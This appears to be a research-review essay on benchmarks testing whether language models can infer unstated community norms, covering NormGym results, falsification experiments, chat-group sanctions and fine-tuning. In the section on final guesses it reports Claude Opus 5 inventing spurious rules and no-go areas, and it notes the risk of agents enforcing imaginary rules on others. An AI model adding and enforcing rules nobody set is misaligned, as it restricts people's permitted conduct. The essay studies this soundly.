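Li and colleagues arranged every test episode so that the shortest path breaks the norm. If the norm forbids the bottom door, for instance, the newcomer's seat is close to that door. A planner that ignores the norm therefore fails every episode, whereas in Cranefield and Dhiman's robot task an agent that knew nothing could comply about 82% of the time by accident. An agent could still avoid violations by standing still, so an episode counts as a success only if the agent also reaches both goals.

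Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement-learning agents for a million steps on each norm. Agents penalized for violations and collisions spent more than half their time waiting, and the better version succeeded in only 12.7% of café episodes. Without the penalties, one version reached all its goals but usually broke the norm on the way, so it succeeded in only 6.7% of episodes.

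### Success rates

| | Café | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each of 25 norms | 88% | 88% |

The three leading models did only slightly worse in new layouts, so most of what they had learned was not specific to the café. These scores are for models available in September 2026, and newer ones may do better.

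The most informative comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol's results when it knows the norm and when it doesn't. The model, the moves and the café are the same in both cases, so the gap of 47 percentage points shows how much worse it does when it has to discover the norm. Only about 9% of episodes fail when it knows the norm. Discovery includes seeing the red marks and remembering them, so the gap doesn't show that the model reasons badly about evidence it has noticed.

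The gap was widest for the coordination norms, which all concern the shape of a line. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 21% of these episodes when it had to learn the norm and 92% when it was told the norm. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67% without being told, and its entire lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from these norms. On the allocation norms, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 48% of episodes and Claude Opus 5 in 30%.

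The ranking of the top two models is uncertain. Each model learned each norm only once, so a wrong guess could spoil all three café episodes for that norm. With 50 norms, luck alone could easily shift a score near 50% by about 7 points.

Li and colleagues reported the best human attempt at each norm, so the human figure doesn't show that people usually outperform the models. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm. If every attempt had an independent 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The researchers included this result to show that people can solve the tasks, not to estimate average human performance.

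### What changes a model's guess

Li and colleagues studied how the models learned by having GPT-5.6 Sol compare every guess with the true norm and score it from 1 to 7. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions.

The guesses improved most after a model violated a norm itself, less after other agents violated one, and hardly at all after other agents complied. Most people who took the test said they had relied either on watching others or equally on others' behavior and their own violations.

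In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other color groups when moving. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this rule, without being penalized. The model kept its guess until it received a penalty itself. In NormGym, one unpunished move of this kind refutes the rule, because the community punishes every violation. Even if it punished only 5% of violations, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be about 1 in 7,000. There were about three of these moves per step, so detecting one didn't require a long memory.

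The case is striking, but there are reasons to expect some of the general pattern even from a good learner:

- **Compliance is often weak evidence.** The agent may have had no attractive way of breaking the norm.
- **A model's own violations are especially relevant to its guess.** If it was trying to comply, a penalty usually means that its guess was wrong or incomplete. Another agent's violation may fit the guess perfectly well.
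- **The models received better records of their own violations.** The prompt states in words when the newcomer has received a sanction, and its memory keeps up to five older examples as well as the last ten steps. Other agents' sanctions appear only as marks in the current image. The model loses them at the next step unless it has mentioned them in its reasoning or its guess.

The third point is a flaw in the comparison. Giving the models an equally good written record of everyone's sanctions would show how much of the difference comes from their reasoning. This flaw probably doesn't explain the 173 moves, since the model could see in each new image that nobody had received a penalty.

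The final guesses also contained many rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules, of which 43% were spurious and 29% repeated the instructions, for example about avoiding collisions. It correctly worked out that the line should bend left, but then added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. It could still get the best score because an imaginary restriction does no harm in this test unless it stops the agent from reaching its goals. Imaginary rules would be a bigger problem if the agent started enforcing them on others.

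### Looking for evidence against a guess

An agent that wrongly infers that an area is off limits will stay out, receive no penalty and get no evidence of its mistake. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Failing to Falsify*, which adapts an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and let them test other sets of three numbers. Someone who suspects "increasing even numbers" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. The real rule is "any increasing numbers", which they could discover only by testing a set that breaks their guess, such as 1, 2, 3.

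The researchers tested eleven models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. The models mostly proposed numbers that fit their current guess at the rule, and found the correct rule in 6% to 73% of games. Models that tested more numbers that broke their guessed rule tended to succeed more often. Two kinds of instruction that encourage such tests raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned step by step, but had mixed results for the other five.

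These were older models. A wrong test in the number game carries no penalty, but in NormGym it may lose the agent 20 points, and in a real community it may annoy or hurt someone. Watching whether other people are sanctioned for an action is a much safer way to test a guess, so it is more worrying that the models neglect this evidence.

### Distinguishing habits from norms

A model could also succeed by copying its neighbors without knowing which of their habits the community enforces. To test for this, Li and colleagues chose eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in every episode, and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after each move. Nobody punished agents that lacked the habit. The model still had a perfect score on six of the norms and never reported the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbid a particular door. In one of these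 cases, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about lining up and giving way.

This is a better result than Wynn and colleagues got in their debates, where models copied unenforced habits along with the norm. But Li and colleagues used only norms that the model had already mastered, so their test doesn't show how habits affect the model when the norm is hard to find.

Another result from Wynn and colleagues shows how good imitation can hide a failure to learn the rule. Their most successful design gave a second model examples of the community's messages, without stating a rule, and had it edit the newcomer's messages to match. Compliance averaged about 61%. With a small Qwen model as the editor, compliance was 62% for a norm of starting messages with the invented word "gramblix", but only 1.6% when the word was "zorbax". A model that had inferred the rule "start with this word" should have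 followed both norms.

### Communities that don't explain themselves

Learning norms is easier in NormGym than in real life. A norm never changes during an episode, sanctions are immediate and visible to everyone, and the neighbors follow fixed programs. The prompt also tells the model that a norm may apply, that a red X means a violation, and that its job is to work out the norm. Normative competence includes detecting sanctions, and the prompt removes most of that difficulty.

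The prompt also states the 20-point penalty, which gives the model a motive to learn the norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) criticizes this practice in research on norms among language models, because it can't reveal what the models would treat as a reward or punishment if nobody told them. NormGym can therefore show whether a model can learn a norm, but not whether it would do so without instructions.

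Models do much worse without such help. In the debates, the newcomer had instructions to restore the discussion if others stopped engaging, but the instructions didn't mention a norm. Wynn and colleagues found that a newcomer with only a memory of past debates rarely followed the norm, even when the newcomer was a version of Claude Sonnet.

Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, studied a more natural setting, in which six models joined simulated group chats with unstated norms. In one chat, members responded to bad news with dark jokes instead of sympathy. Other language models played the members and showed disapproval when a norm was broken. Claude Opus 4.7 apologized, changed its tone or otherwise backed down within three turns after 84.3% of these sanctions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so after 79.7%. The four open models ranged from 57.6% to 71.9%. Overall, the models backed down more often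 after open criticism (80.4%) than after mockery (61.4%), perhaps because they didn't always recognize mockery as disapproval. A model that backs down has noticed the disapproval but may not have identified the norm.

Chat norms are more familiar than NormGym's, so Jacniacki and Bilski used pairs of opposite norms to distinguish learning from habit. The models complied 99.3% of the time when a group expected informal address, but only 64.3% when it expected formal address. A test with only informal groups would have overstated how well the models learn norms.

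The chats also provide some evidence that models learn from others' behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to break a norm less often after their first violation if they had seen more examples of the norm beforehand. The open models showed no clear pattern. The correlation in the first two models could also arise because some norms are easier to follow. A model would tend to first break an easier norm later, after seeing more examples, and would also break it less often afterwards. Randomly varying the number of examples would be a better test.

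### Training models to learn norms

Li and colleagues tried to improve norm learning by fine-tuning a small, 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, with separate training for each family. The test norms were closely related to the training norms. For example, the model trained on bans on the left and bottom doors, and the test included a ban on the right door.

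The most successful training combined two exercises, choosing a permitted move and judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. It raised the success rate in the café from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 episodes). In the exercises themselves, when the researchers gave the model a record of past events involving a test norm, its accuracy rose from 26% to 57% at choosing moves and from 53% to 84% at judging them. The model had become better at using a record prepared for it, but this helped only a little when it had to explore the café, form its own guess about the norm and act on it. Its guesses still hardly changed after it observed other agents.

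A larger model might benefit more from the same training. The choice of exercise could also matter, since neither exercise rewarded the model for improving its stated guess. Jhaveri and colleagues had more success training models to imitate the reasoning that instructions about counterexamples had produced. The trained models also did better at a different task, working out which objects activate a machine. A similar exercise for norms might train a model to check its guess against what its neighbors do without being punished.
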